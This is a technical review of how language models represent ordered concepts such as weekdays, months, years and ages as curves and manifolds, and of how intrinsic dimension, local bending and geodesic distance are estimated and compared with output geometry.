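| 2 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 1.63 | 1.11 |
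| 3 | 0.125 | 1.32 | 2.27 | 1.34 |

For the same seven points, the mean ratio over all pairs of days is 1.63 in six dimensions and 1.15 in two. A different rate of decay would give different numbers, but dropping the faster waves would still lower the ratio, because they always lengthen single steps proportionally more than longer distances. The value for a word's similarity to itself is also unreliable, because the exponential fit to the months fails there. An error in that value would change every distance but not the order of the waves.

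Years do not wrap around, so the first and last have neighbours on one side only. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too, and the result is again a set of waves, though they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The first component separates early years from late ones and the second separates the middle from both ends, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. (Arches in such plots can also have less interesting causes.) In both cases the amplitude of a wave with frequency k is proportional to

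1 / √(1 + σ²k²),

where σ is the distance over which similarity decays. Slow waves are therefore the largest, and the faster ones appear as ripples in the later components. The waves also explain why a linear probe can read the year from a curve, since a few of them add up to a fair approximation of a straight ramp.

These predictions match the Wikipedia embeddings well, and also the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. In three dimensions the months form a saddle, because the third component is the wave with two cycles a year. Most of the mismatches have obvious causes. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that those years are not interchangeable with others. "May" sits off the circle because it is also a verb, and in Gemma it moves back onto it when the prompt makes clear that the word means the month. The theory correctly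 predicts the relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute scale.

When Karkada and colleagues erased all information about which months occur together, the months still formed a circle in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. Their order comes from other words that follow the seasons, such as "ski" and "beach". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

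### Circles that don't come from word counts

Whether a network arranges the months in a circle depends on how tightly it has to compress its inputs. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, small networks compress lists of the words in a passage and then reconstruct them. With 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 words, the months formed a circle. As the number of dimensions grew, the months' vectors became perpendicular and the circle disappeared, because perpendicular vectors of equal length are all the same distance apart. Roman numerals stayed in order up to a larger number of dimensions.

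The same paper also describes circles that word counts cannot explain. One network learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number, as on a clock, and another learned the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no two inputs were correlated. The networks still learned a circle and a map, because the tasks call for sines, cosines and coordinates. Keeping only those dimensions gave 94% accuracy on the addition task and 93% on the direction task, while removing them reduced accuracy to 3% and 22%. We therefore can't tell from a circle alone whether it came from the text or the task.

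### Distance along the curve and distance in the concept

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, assume nothing about word counts and derive a narrower result, about length only. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as dates and the number of days separating them, and scale every representation to unit norm. They assume that values and representations correspond one to one, with no jumps, and that for values close together, cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared concept distance.

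The result then takes two steps. Vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. For two values a small distance t apart, c is about 1 + g′(0)t², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero and is negative, so the straight line between them is about

√(−2g′(0)) · t.

Each small step along the manifold is therefore proportional to the step in the concept, with the same constant everywhere, so the same proportion holds for whole paths. On a circle of radius 1, the cosine of a small angle t is about 1 − t²/2, so g′(0) is −1/2 and the constant is 1.

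The theorem does not determine the distortion ratio, because its second assumption covers only nearby values. The straight-line distance between distant values can be almost anything, so a simple arc and a heavily rippled curve can both satisfy the theorem.

Modell and colleagues tested whether estimated distances along the manifold correlate with distances in the concept. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, the correlation was 0.97. Colours fitted the colour wheel only weakly. Both tests worked only after the researchers projected the representations onto the first few principal components, although the remaining components also had clear structure.

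GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999 were in almost perfect order along the curve, but the distances did not fit because recent years were too far apart. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is GPT-2's release year, raised the correlation to 0.99. A model may well represent recent years in more detail, but this is weaker evidence than the evidence from the dates, because one can always relabel the points on a curve so that their spacing matches the distance along it. The test is strict only if one chooses the scale before looking at the data.

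This theory and the exponential fit to word counts also disagree about small steps. Near zero, an exponential falls in proportion to distance rather than to its square. The straight line between neighbours then shrinks only as the square root of their spacing, so sampling four times as many values doubles the length of the path. This growth eventually stops because a real model keeps a limited number of waves, but until then, twelve months and 365 dates can give different ratios for the same curve. Plotting similarity against distance for the closest values will show whether similarity falls in proportion to distance or to its square.

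### Many values in few dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku winds because the model has limited room to keep the counts distinct. Suppose the model can distinguish neighbouring counts only if their vectors are at least one unit apart. On a straight line centred on zero, 150 counts need vectors up to about 75 units long. On a circle, a radius of 24 is enough, and in more dimensions a winding curve can fit within a smaller radius still. Long vectors are a problem because a transformer repeatedly rescales its activations to a standard length. After rescaling, a straight line covers at most half a circle, however long it was.

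To illustrate this, they took 150 points on a circle and made each one similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. This is easy in 150 dimensions. When they kept only the best five dimensions, the curve rippled. Similarity no longer fell smoothly to zero with distance, but went negative and then positive again. These are the same waves as in the weekday example, with all but the slowest removed.

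The ripples also appeared without any projection in a simulation by Gurnee and colleagues. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the others. The points settled into a rippling curve. Narrowing the range of attraction, which amounts to requiring finer resolution, made the curve bend more. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball.

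So the finer the distinctions a model has to make over a long range, the less smooth its curve should be. Haiku fits this, since its curve for the characters remaining covers a shorter range and needs only two dimensions for most of its variance. The ripples are optimal for the pattern of similarities that Gurnee and colleagues assumed, but they did not show that training optimizes for that pattern. Projecting activations onto a few components can create the rise and fall in similarity, so tests for it should use the full activations.

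Extra dimensions also let later layers read more from the activation. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it can only combine the functions of the concept that the dimensions already encode. If they encode only the year, no linear readout peaks in the 1980s, but adding the square of the year makes a peak possible. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fitted functions of the release year to Llama 2 7B's activations for thousands of songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Five functions were enough for linear readouts to approximately separate the decades.

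### Imposing a shape during training

The evidence so far comes mostly from shapes that networks developed by themselves. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, tried the reverse and imposed a shape during training to see whether the model would learn faster. They used a helix for numbers, which gives each number a position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000, plus a term that grows with the number. To the usual training loss they added a multiple of

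1 − CKA,

where CKA measures how closely the dot products between the model's number activations match those between the target points, after centring both. CKA is 1 when the two shapes are identical apart from shifting, rotating and rescaling, so the model remains free to choose where in activation space to put the helix.

In the main experiment, a model with 53 million parameters trained on 300 million tokens, 2% of them arithmetic. The extra loss was active from 5% to 40% of the way through training. It raised accuracy on new addition problems from 18% to 70%, averaged over training and over eight runs. A shuffled helix, with the same positions assigned to the wrong numbers, gave no gain. Models that learn faster score higher on an average over training, and the gap narrowed to 69% against 85% when the models trained on four times as much text. The advantage in average accuracy held in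 models of up to 1.07 billion parameters.

Shapes other than the helix also help. In a setting with more arithmetic, a target with one circle per digit reached 85%, compared with 88% for the helix. The tokenizer treats every number up to 999 as a single token, so the model has to learn that 47 is four tens and seven units. Both targets supply this information. When Hong and colleagues split numbers into digits instead, the helix added little.

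A shape can also be wrong for the task. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on addition, subtraction and multiplication together. The helix raised accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12 to 21 points but lowered it on multiplication by 11 to 12 points. Adding a fixed number shifts every point along the helix in the same way, but multiplying does not. They also tried hand-made shapes for 36 concepts. Excluding targets that gave away the answer, only the shapes for numbers and months reliably helped.

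In the same model, number and month representations reached half their final resemblance to the expected shapes within 21 billion tokens of training, while the ability to answer questions like "three months after March" took 84 billion or 630 billion tokens, depending on the concept. This fits the idea that word counts produce the curve first and the model later learns to compute with it.

### Traits without a natural scale

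All of these theories require a distance between values. Months and temperatures have one, but honesty, politeness and most emotions do not. Without a distance between pride and contentment, for example, we can't fit a similarity curve or compare concept distance with length along the manifold. Modell and colleagues name emotions as a difficult case and suggest learning the distance from the data, but don't say how. The theory of Karkada and colleagues also doesn't cover hierarchies, such as animals and their breeds, or how context changes an activation from layer to layer.

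Finding more curves for concepts with obvious scales doesn't fill this gap. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, expected curved shapes based on the word-count theory and found them in Llama 3.1 8B for age, temperature and colour. For a trait like honesty, researchers would have to choose a scale before looking at the activations, perhaps by asking people to rate the prompts.

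## Collecting activations and estimating dimension and local bending

Before measuring distances, one has to choose the prompts, layer and token position, and decide how much to average or compress the activations. Each choice can change the measured shape. It also helps to first estimate the intrinsic dimension of the set of points and how much it bends within small neighbourhoods. The formulas are simple, but the estimates are easy to misread because even nearest neighbours are far apart in many dimensions.

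### Prompts that vary one concept

Ideally, the prompts vary one concept and keep everything else the same. The weekday swaps by Gupta and colleagues come close, since the preceding words are the same for all seven days. Using a single template, such as "Two days from Monday is", keeps even more constant, but the template itself may cause the shape found. Using many templates guards against this but makes the activations for each day more spread out.

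Uncontrolled differences between samples can reverse a comparison of their intrinsic dimensions. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 activations for each. Nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension at nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample only about 43. When both samples had 25 words with 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

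### Layer and token position

The best layer depends on the token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the weekday circle appears at the last token only in later layers. The concept's own token is the obvious choice, but the shape there may partly reflect the word rather than its meaning. The last token's activation can include information from the whole prompt, which helps when no single word expresses the concept, but it also reflects what the model is about to write. Picking the layer with the clearest shape favours layers where the shape looks clear by chance, so it is safer to pick the layer on one set of prompts and measure the shape on another.

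*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) leaves the final layer out of most of its plots because a normalisation step that applies only there changes the activations drastically.

Some studies pool many tokens from each text, which gives more points, but the points are not independent. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses up to 30 tokens from each of 50 maths problems, so its dimension estimates rest on at most 1,500 points. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues point out that pooling also gives frequent words more weight. They argue that frequent words cluster tightly, and that bending is hard to see within a tight cluster.

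### Averages, principal components and sample size

Averaging n activations that share a concept value shrinks independent noise by a factor of √n, so a centroid of 100 prompts has a tenth of the noise of a single activation. Averaging also removes real variation among those activations. Suppose the wording of a prompt moves "Wednesday" around the circle by anything up to 30 degrees in either direction. The centroid then falls inside the circle, at about 95% of its radius, and the seven centroids don't show whether neighbouring days overlap. If some days spread more than others, their centroids move further inward, so the centroids no longer lie on a circle even though the activations do.

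Keeping only the top principal components speeds up computation and removes low-variance directions, many of which are noise. Those that aren't noise can matter a lot. In the weekday example based on word counts, dropping them made the curve look much less bent. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) also finds that the MLP blocks in middle layers need more components for a faithful reconstruction, so keeping the same number in every layer discards more there. This pattern hardly depends on the text, as the layer-by-layer values for a Chinese corpus correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with those for English ones.

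Rescaling activations can create bending, because dividing each one by its length puts them all on a sphere and turns most straight lines into arcs. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the mean but does not rescale. It also drops the longest and shortest 5% of activations, which hardly changed the dimension and bending profiles.

The number of points needed depends on the dimension. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵈ, so halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2ᵈ times as many points. That is twice as many on a curve and about a million times as many in 20 dimensions.

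### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

The most common estimate of intrinsic dimension, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to them, and let μ = r₂/r₁. If points are spread evenly around the chosen one, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball of radius r₂/x takes up a share x⁻ᵈ of that volume, so

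P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ.

It follows that ln μ has an average of 1/d. The estimate is therefore the number of points N divided by the sum of their ln μ:

d ≈ N / Σ ln μ.

If ln μ averages 0.05, the estimated dimension is 20, and the second neighbour is typically only about 5% further away than the first. With 10,000 independent points, the random error is about 1%, much smaller than the errors from broken assumptions.

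*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) describes a version that makes some of those errors visible. It sorts the values of μ, computes the fraction F of points at or below each value, and plots −ln(1 − F) against ln μ. The points should form a straight line through the origin with slope d, so a bent line suggests an error.

The estimator assumes that the points are a random sample, that their density is constant out to the second neighbour, and that the dimension is the same everywhere. Centroids are not a random sample. If the centroids of the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, each has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so every ln μ is 0 and the estimated dimension is infinite. The estimator is therefore suitable only for individual activations.

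Noise raises the estimate because it adds a similar amount to every squared distance, which pulls μ towards 1. For a point with neighbours at distances 1 and 2, ln μ is 0.69. If noise adds 10 to both squared distances, they become 11 and 14, and ln μ falls to 0.12. If every point were like this one, the estimate would rise from 1.4 to 8.3. But Schulte and Rügamer show on synthetic data that the estimator underestimates the dimension when it is high, and that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

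Using more distant neighbours makes a dimension estimate less sensitive to noise, but it may also change what the estimate measures. Osman and colleagues used an estimator called GRIDE, which compares the distances to neighbours number k/2 and k. Activations for the same word cluster together, so with m examples of each word, both neighbours can be examples of the same word as long as k is below m. The estimate then describes how context changes that word's activations. Once k/2 reaches m, both neighbours must be other words, and the estimate describes variation across the vocabulary. They varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000, and the estimate switched between the two at the values of k expected from m.

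The same problem affects weekdays, which also form separate clusters. With 200 prompts per day, a point's two nearest neighbours will nearly always be from the same day, so the two-nearest-neighbour estimate measures the dimension of the variation within a day, not of the circle. One would have to compare the 200th and 400th nearest neighbours to be sure of reaching other days.

### Two estimates of local bending

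One way to measure bending is to fit a flat plane to a point's neighbours and see how much of their variance lies outside it. For a short arc of a circle of radius r that extends a distance s either side of its midpoint, the best-fitting line misses a share of about

s² / (15r²).

Doubling the radius of the neighbourhood quadruples this share, whereas a fixed amount of noise contributes less as the neighbourhood grows. Measuring at several radii therefore helps distinguish the two, because a share that rises with radius suggests bending and one that falls suggests noise.

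Zaher and colleagues make this comparison with 30 and 200 neighbours. They use the two-nearest-neighbour estimate to set the dimension of the plane. They then subtract the smaller neighbourhood's share of variance outside the plane from the larger one's, replace negative results with zero, and average over the layer. In 20 dimensions, however, the radius that holds 200 neighbours is only about 10% larger than the one that holds 30, so the two scales hardly differ. The number of neighbours also affects the result directly. Thirty neighbours span at most 30 directions, so the best 20 capture at least two-thirds of the variance, but with 200 neighbours the minimum is only a tenth. The measure can therefore be above zero for flat, noisy data, and needs a flat comparison set with the same noise and sample size.

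The other approach measures how far the tangent space turns between neighbours. Zaher and colleagues fit a plane to the 50 nearest neighbours of each point, compare it with the planes at the five nearest points, and average sin² of the angles between them. The result is 0 if the planes coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. On a circle, points 5 degrees apart give 0.008, and neighbouring weekdays, which are about 51 degrees apart, give 0.61. The value therefore depends on sampling density, and one has to divide the angle by the distance between the points to get a curvature.

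Both methods rely on fitted planes, which can be poor estimates of the tangent spaces. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) tested such planes on a small network whose true tangent spaces were known. Planes fitted to neighbouring activations were noisy, partly because some neighbours belonged to other pieces of the manifold. Another method recovered the true spaces almost perfectly. It fits planes to the vocabulary's input embeddings and uses the network's derivatives to map them to later layers. However, the resulting planes describe how an activation would move under hypothetical changes to the input, which may differ from how activations vary in real text.

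### Dimension and bending across layers

Most studies find that intrinsic dimension is small compared with the ambient dimension and highest in the middle layers. Zaher and colleagues collected 50,000 activations per layer from web text. They found dimensions of about 15 to 26 at six layers of two Gemma 2 models, whose activation spaces have 2,304 and 3,584 dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports intrinsic dimensions of 1–3% of the ambient dimension for six smaller models. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, that would be roughly 8 to 23.

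The pattern has exceptions. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds a second peak near the end of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen models. Bernas and colleagues find a dip in the middle of EuroBERT, a model that reads text in both directions. The table gives their late-training estimates from the two-nearest-neighbour method, followed by those from a method based on a graph of neighbouring points.

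| Model | Method | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Two neighbours | 45 | 68 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | Graph | 19 | 24 | 5 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Two neighbours | 44 | 64 | 15 |
| SmolLM2-360M | Graph | 15 | 23 | 5 |
| EuroBERT-210M | Two neighbours | 68 | 34 | 45 |
| EuroBERT-210M | Graph | 24 | 12 | 22 |

Dimension estimates are hard to interpret without knowing the method and how the data were prepared. The two methods agree on the profile, but their estimates differ by a factor of two to three on the same data. Bernas and colleagues also re-expressed MLP activations in a smaller set of learned directions before estimating dimension, so their numbers are not comparable with those for Gemma.

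In both Gemma models, the two measures of bending rise through the early layers and then level off, while the dimension falls again towards the end. The two measures have a correlation of 0.98, but they use the same neighbours and the same plane dimension, so their agreement only weakly confirms either one. Zaher and colleagues use these profiles to predict how sparse autoencoder error changes with dictionary size.

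Schulte and Rügamer argue strongly against taking the rise in estimated dimension in the early layers literally. They prove that a map that stretches distances by at most a limited factor cannot increase intrinsic dimension. Network layers are such maps, so the true dimension must stay the same or fall from layer to layer. For language models it is exactly zero, because there are only countably many token sequences and each gives a single point.

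The estimators measure how many directions are noticeable at the distance between neighbours. A long two-dimensional ribbon one hundredth of a unit wide looks one-dimensional if neighbours are a unit apart, but looks two-dimensional once a layer stretches its width a hundredfold. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates closely track how evenly variance is spread over linear directions, and they recommend reporting that spread as well. The middle-layer peak is therefore a real change in geometry, but it isn't evidence that the model has added degrees of freedom.

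### Pieces of different dimension

A single dimension for a whole layer also assumes that the activations form one manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* for input embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any processing. For each token, they counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. The slope gives the local dimension, and it should stay constant on a gently curved manifold. The table shows how many tokens had a significant change of slope, and the quartiles of the local dimension at small and larger radii.

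| Model | Tokens | Rejections | Small radius | Larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 at all three | 8, 11, 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 |

Only about 0.1% of tokens fail the test, and very tight bending could also cause a failure. The wide range of local dimensions is better evidence against a single manifold. However, Llemma's value of 4,096 equals the full ambient dimension, so it seems to be the estimator's upper limit rather than a real measurement.

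Mabrok accepts the result for input embeddings but argues that later layers organise activations into a smooth manifold. The low dimensions he reports do not establish this, because a collection of separate pieces can also have a low average dimension. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) estimates the dimension around individual points in three models and finds that the estimates vary widely within each layer. Some of this may be estimation error, but the variation is still enough reason to report the distribution as well as the mean.

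A mean can be badly misleading when the data lie on pieces of different dimension. The two-nearest-neighbour method averages ln μ, which amounts to averaging 1/d. If half the points lie on pieces of dimension 2 and half on pieces of dimension 50, the average is 0.26 and the estimated dimension is 3.8, which describes neither half. Separate pieces also complicate the distortion ratio, because no path along the manifold connects them. Any geodesic distance between them therefore depends on how the researcher bridges the gap.

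## Measuring length along a curve when the concept has a known order

When activations form separate clusters, as the weekdays do, a researcher has to choose a path between them. If the concept has a known order, the path can follow it, going from Monday's centroid to Tuesday's and on through the week. Wurgaft and colleagues measured distances this way in Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with distances between the model's output distributions. They found close agreement and concluded that activations and outputs have approximately the same geometry. However, much of that agreement comes from joining both sets of points in the same order.

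### Fitting a curve through centroids

The prompts were questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with similar ones for months, letters and people's ages. Wurgaft and colleagues took the activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32 and kept the top 64 principal components. The weekday task has only 49 prompts, so its activations vary in at most 48 directions and keeping 64 components discards nothing.

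They then averaged the activations of prompts with the same correct answer, whether or not the model gave that answer. Each centroid averages seven prompts for a weekday or month, about ten for an age, and only two for a letter. Averaging two prompts removes little noise, and noise lengthens a path by adding sideways movement to every step.

Next, they fitted a cubic spline that passes exactly through every centroid. A cubic spline is a chain of cubic curves, here one between each pair of neighboring centroids, whose slopes and rates of bending match where they meet. Fitting it requires a coordinate that gives each centroid's place along the curve. For letters and ages, they used the position in the sequence and left the curve open. For weekdays and months, they used the angle in the plane of the top two principal components and closed the curve into a loop.

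If s(u) is the point on the curve at coordinate u, the distance along the curve between two centroids is

L = ‖s(u₁) − s(u₀)‖ + ‖s(u₂) − s(u₁)‖ + … + ‖s(u₁₅₀) − s(u₁₄₉)‖,

where the u's divide the stretch between the centroids into 150 equal parts.

A spline is longer than the straight steps between its centroids because it bows outward between them. For seven days on a perfect circle the difference is 3%, but it can be much larger in more dimensions. For the weekday curve predicted from word counts, which uses six dimensions, the spline makes each step about 20% longer. The distortion ratio for neighbouring days therefore rises from 1.00 to about 1.2, even though no activation has to lie on the curve between the centroids.

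*Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) applies the same construction to ten lengths of time, from one day to 500 years, in seven models. It divides the length of the whole curve by the straight-line distance between its ends. The text describes this ratio as falling towards 1 in the middle layers, but the averages in the paper's table range from 3.25 to 6.18. Ten equidistant points, which have no meaningful arrangement, would give a ratio of at least 9, because the curve takes nine steps to reach a point one step away. In the first layer, the four Qwen3 models have ratios of 7.3 to 8.0, which suggest nearly equidistant centroids more than a smooth but strongly bent curve.

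### A matching curve for outputs

For each prompt, Wurgaft and colleagues also recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the seven weekdays, plus one category for every other token. They averaged these by correct answer and fitted a curve through the averages. This requires a distance between probability distributions, and they chose the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = (1/√2) · √[ (√p₁ − √q₁)² + (√p₂ − √q₂)² + … ].

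It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

Taking square roots turns every distribution into a point on a sphere of radius 1, because the squared coordinates are the probabilities, which add up to 1. Ordinary geometry then applies. Square roots also give more weight to changes in small probabilities. With two possible outcomes, moving one of them from 1% to 2% covers a distance of 0.030, while moving it from 50% to 51% covers only 0.007. The larger distance is appropriate because the change from 1% to 2% is much easier to detect in a sample of outcomes.

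A spline fitted directly to these points would leave the sphere between them. Halfway between certainty about Monday and certainty about Tuesday, for example, it might pass through (0.5, 0.5), whose squares add up to 0.5 instead of 1. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore projected the points onto a flat space that touches the sphere, fitted the spline there, and mapped it back onto the sphere. Even the shortest path along the sphere is longer than the straight line between its endpoints. For two distributions that don't overlap, the shortest path is a quarter-turn, with a length of 1.11.

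The output points for weekdays form a rough circle. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the same work, explains that when the model answers Monday, it gives Sunday and Tuesday higher probabilities than Thursday. If the model always put all its probability on one day, any two of the seven distributions would be exactly 1 apart and the points would not form a circle.

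### How well the distances agree

Wurgaft and colleagues correlated distances along the activation curve with distances along the output curve. For comparison, they correlated straight-line distances in activation space with distances along the output curve.

| Task | Centroids | Curve | Along both curves | Straight line in activation space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | closed | 0.99 | 0.89 |
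| Months | 12 | closed | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 24 | open | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 91 | open | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The number of distances behind each correlation is a poor measure of how much data there is. For weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues added four interpolated points on the path between every pair of days. This gives 91 points and about 4,000 pairs, but all of them come from seven centroids. They did leave out pairs of points on the same path, which would have raised the correlation automatically. The correlation for ages uses only the 91 age centroids.

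The choice of layer also makes agreement more likely, because layer 28 is close to the output. Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the weekday ring on the same prompts and measured how far the output moved. At the last token in layer 28, output distance grew smoothly with distance around the ring. At the weekday's own token in layer 2, it grew in steps, hardly changing near each day and changing quickly between days. They point out that Wurgaft and colleagues measured the agreement where the relation between the two distances is closest to uniform.

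### What a correlation of 0.89 means

Curving the activations into a perfect circle would explain little of the gap between 0.99 and 0.89 for weekdays. Straight-line distance across a circle rises steadily with distance around it, only more slowly towards the far side. For points spread evenly around a circle, the correlation between the two distances is 0.98. The circle therefore accounts for a drop of only 0.02, and the rest of the drop to 0.89 must come from something else.

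The table gives the correlation for several simple shapes, assuming that distance along the output curve grows evenly.

| Activation curve | Correlation of straight line with distance along the curve |
|---|---|
| Half circle, open | 0.99 |
| Full circle, closed | 0.98 |
| Weekday curve predicted from word counts, closed, six dimensions | 0.86 |
| Full circle whose two ends count as far apart | 0.63 |
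| Equidistant points | about 0 |

The measured correlation of 0.89 is close to the value for the word-count curve, which has faster waves in addition to the basic circle. Similar waves could plausibly explain the measured value, but uneven spacing or noise could also lower the correlation.

This interpretation depends on the interpolated points. With only the seven days, the correlation is 0.99 for the perfect circle and 0.98 for the word-count curve, so it barely distinguishes them. Most of the difference comes from the arcs between days, where ordinary text produces no activations.

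The low values for letters and ages are better evidence of bending. An open curve can turn through half a circle and still give 0.99, so 0.71 and especially 0.36 require a curve that is much less straight. For months, part of the drop to 0.53 must have another cause, since even the distance along the activation curve reaches only 0.89.

### Two curves that share only their order

High correlations between distances along two curves are harder to interpret. Suppose the centroids for the 91 ages were all equally far apart in activation space, as random points in many dimensions nearly are. Suppose too the model was always certain of its answer, so that the output distributions were also equidistant. Neither space would then show that 30 is closer to 31 than to 80.

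If we draw a path through each set of points in order of age, every step has about the same length. On both paths, ages 30 and 31 are one step apart and ages 30 and 80 are fifty steps apart. The correlation between the two sets of path lengths is therefore almost exactly 1, while the correlation between the straight-line distances is about 0. Wurgaft and colleagues report a less extreme version of this pattern for ages. Their plots show that the real centroids do form an ordered curve, but the correlations of 0.999 and 0.36 alone don't establish that they do.

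The steps don't even have to be similar on the two curves. Take five points in order, with these distances between neighbours:

| | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Curve B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Steps that are long on one curve tend to be short on the other, with a correlation of −0.82 between their lengths. But the distances along the curves for all ten pairs of points have a correlation of +0.78, because a path between distant points includes all the steps in between. Points 1 and 5, for instance, are 7 apart on both curves.

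The effect grows with the number of points. For two open curves with n independent random steps each, the expected correlation is approximately

1 / (1 + 2.4c²/n),

where c is the standard deviation of the steps divided by their mean. If step lengths are equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, c² is 1/3. This gives about 0.97 for the 24 letters and 0.99 for the 91 ages.

The measured values of 0.999 are higher, so the curves share something besides order, though it may only be that both have fairly even steps. Two unrelated age curves would also reach 0.999 if their steps varied by about 20% around their mean.

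Order has less influence on closed curves, because no two points are more than half the loop apart. The same random steps give a correlation of roughly 0.8 for twelve points and 0.7 for seven. The correlation of 0.89 for months is therefore not far above what order alone could produce. The 0.99 for weekdays is well above that level, although equal steps along both curves would be enough to explain it.

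### The comparison that would settle it

A suitable null comparison would keep the order and randomise the spacing. One would shuffle the steps between neighbouring centroids on the output curve, add them up again into distances, and recompute the correlation with the activation curve. A few thousand shuffles would show whether the real arrangement of long and short steps gives a higher correlation than the shuffled ones. A simpler test is to correlate the step lengths directly. For ages, this tests whether the 90 steps on one curve are long where the 90 steps on the other are long. If all the steps are nearly equal, neither test will show a relationship, and the right conclusion is that each curve is evenly spaced.

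Wurgaft and colleagues ran neither test. Their only baseline is straight-line distance in activation space, which they compare with distance along the output curve. That comparison favours the activation curve, because both curves accumulate length in the same order and the straight line does not. A fairer evaluation would also compare straight-line distances between activations with direct Hellinger distances between outputs. These direct distances don't depend on any order, so in the example of equidistant ages they would correctly show no shared geometry. Hellinger distance is at most 1, so it is most informative for values close enough together that their output distributions overlap.

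A more common null comparison shuffles the labels instead. Gupta and Shenk report p-values from one such test, the Mantel test, which randomly reassigns the points in one table of distances. Shuffling destroys the order, so any two curves that share an order pass easily. The method works better with direct distances, which don't accumulate along a prescribed path. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses direct distances on the same sphere of square roots to compare output distributions between models. The agreement is 0.952 and falls to 0.001 after shuffling, which is good evidence that the models agree.

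### Surfaces

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to two-dimensional concepts that the model learned from its prompt. They assigned ordinary nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring points. With this much context, the model's activations take on the layout of the grid. A second task used a 9 × 9 cylinder, a grid that wraps around in one direction.

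They averaged the activations for each grid point to get a centroid, then fitted a thin-plate spline, the two-dimensional counterpart of a cubic spline, using each centroid's row and column on the grid as its two coordinates. This gives the surface with the least total bending that passes through all the centroids, like a thin metal sheet pinned at those points. For the cylinder, they copied every point one full turn ahead and one full turn behind so that the surface joined up smoothly.

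Distances along the activation surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output surface in both tasks. For straight-line distance in activation space, the correlation was 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder.

Length is harder to measure on a surface than along a curve because many routes connect any two points. Wurgaft and colleagues measured along the straight line in grid coordinates. On a bent surface this may not be the shortest route, just as a straight line on a flat map is usually not the shortest flight. The activation surface for the grid is roughly a half-sphere, so some of their distances are probably longer than the true geodesic distances.

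The imposed layout also matters more here. The model predicts the next word, which belongs to a neighbouring grid point. Two adjacent points have no neighbours in common, so a perfect model would give them output distributions that don't overlap, with a Hellinger distance of 1. Two diagonal points in the middle of the grid share two of their four neighbours, so their distance would be only 0.71. Direct output distances would therefore put diagonal points closer together than adjacent ones. But a surface fitted with the grid's own coordinates will still tend to give longer paths between points that are further apart on the grid, so the correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence that the outputs themselves have the geometry of a grid.

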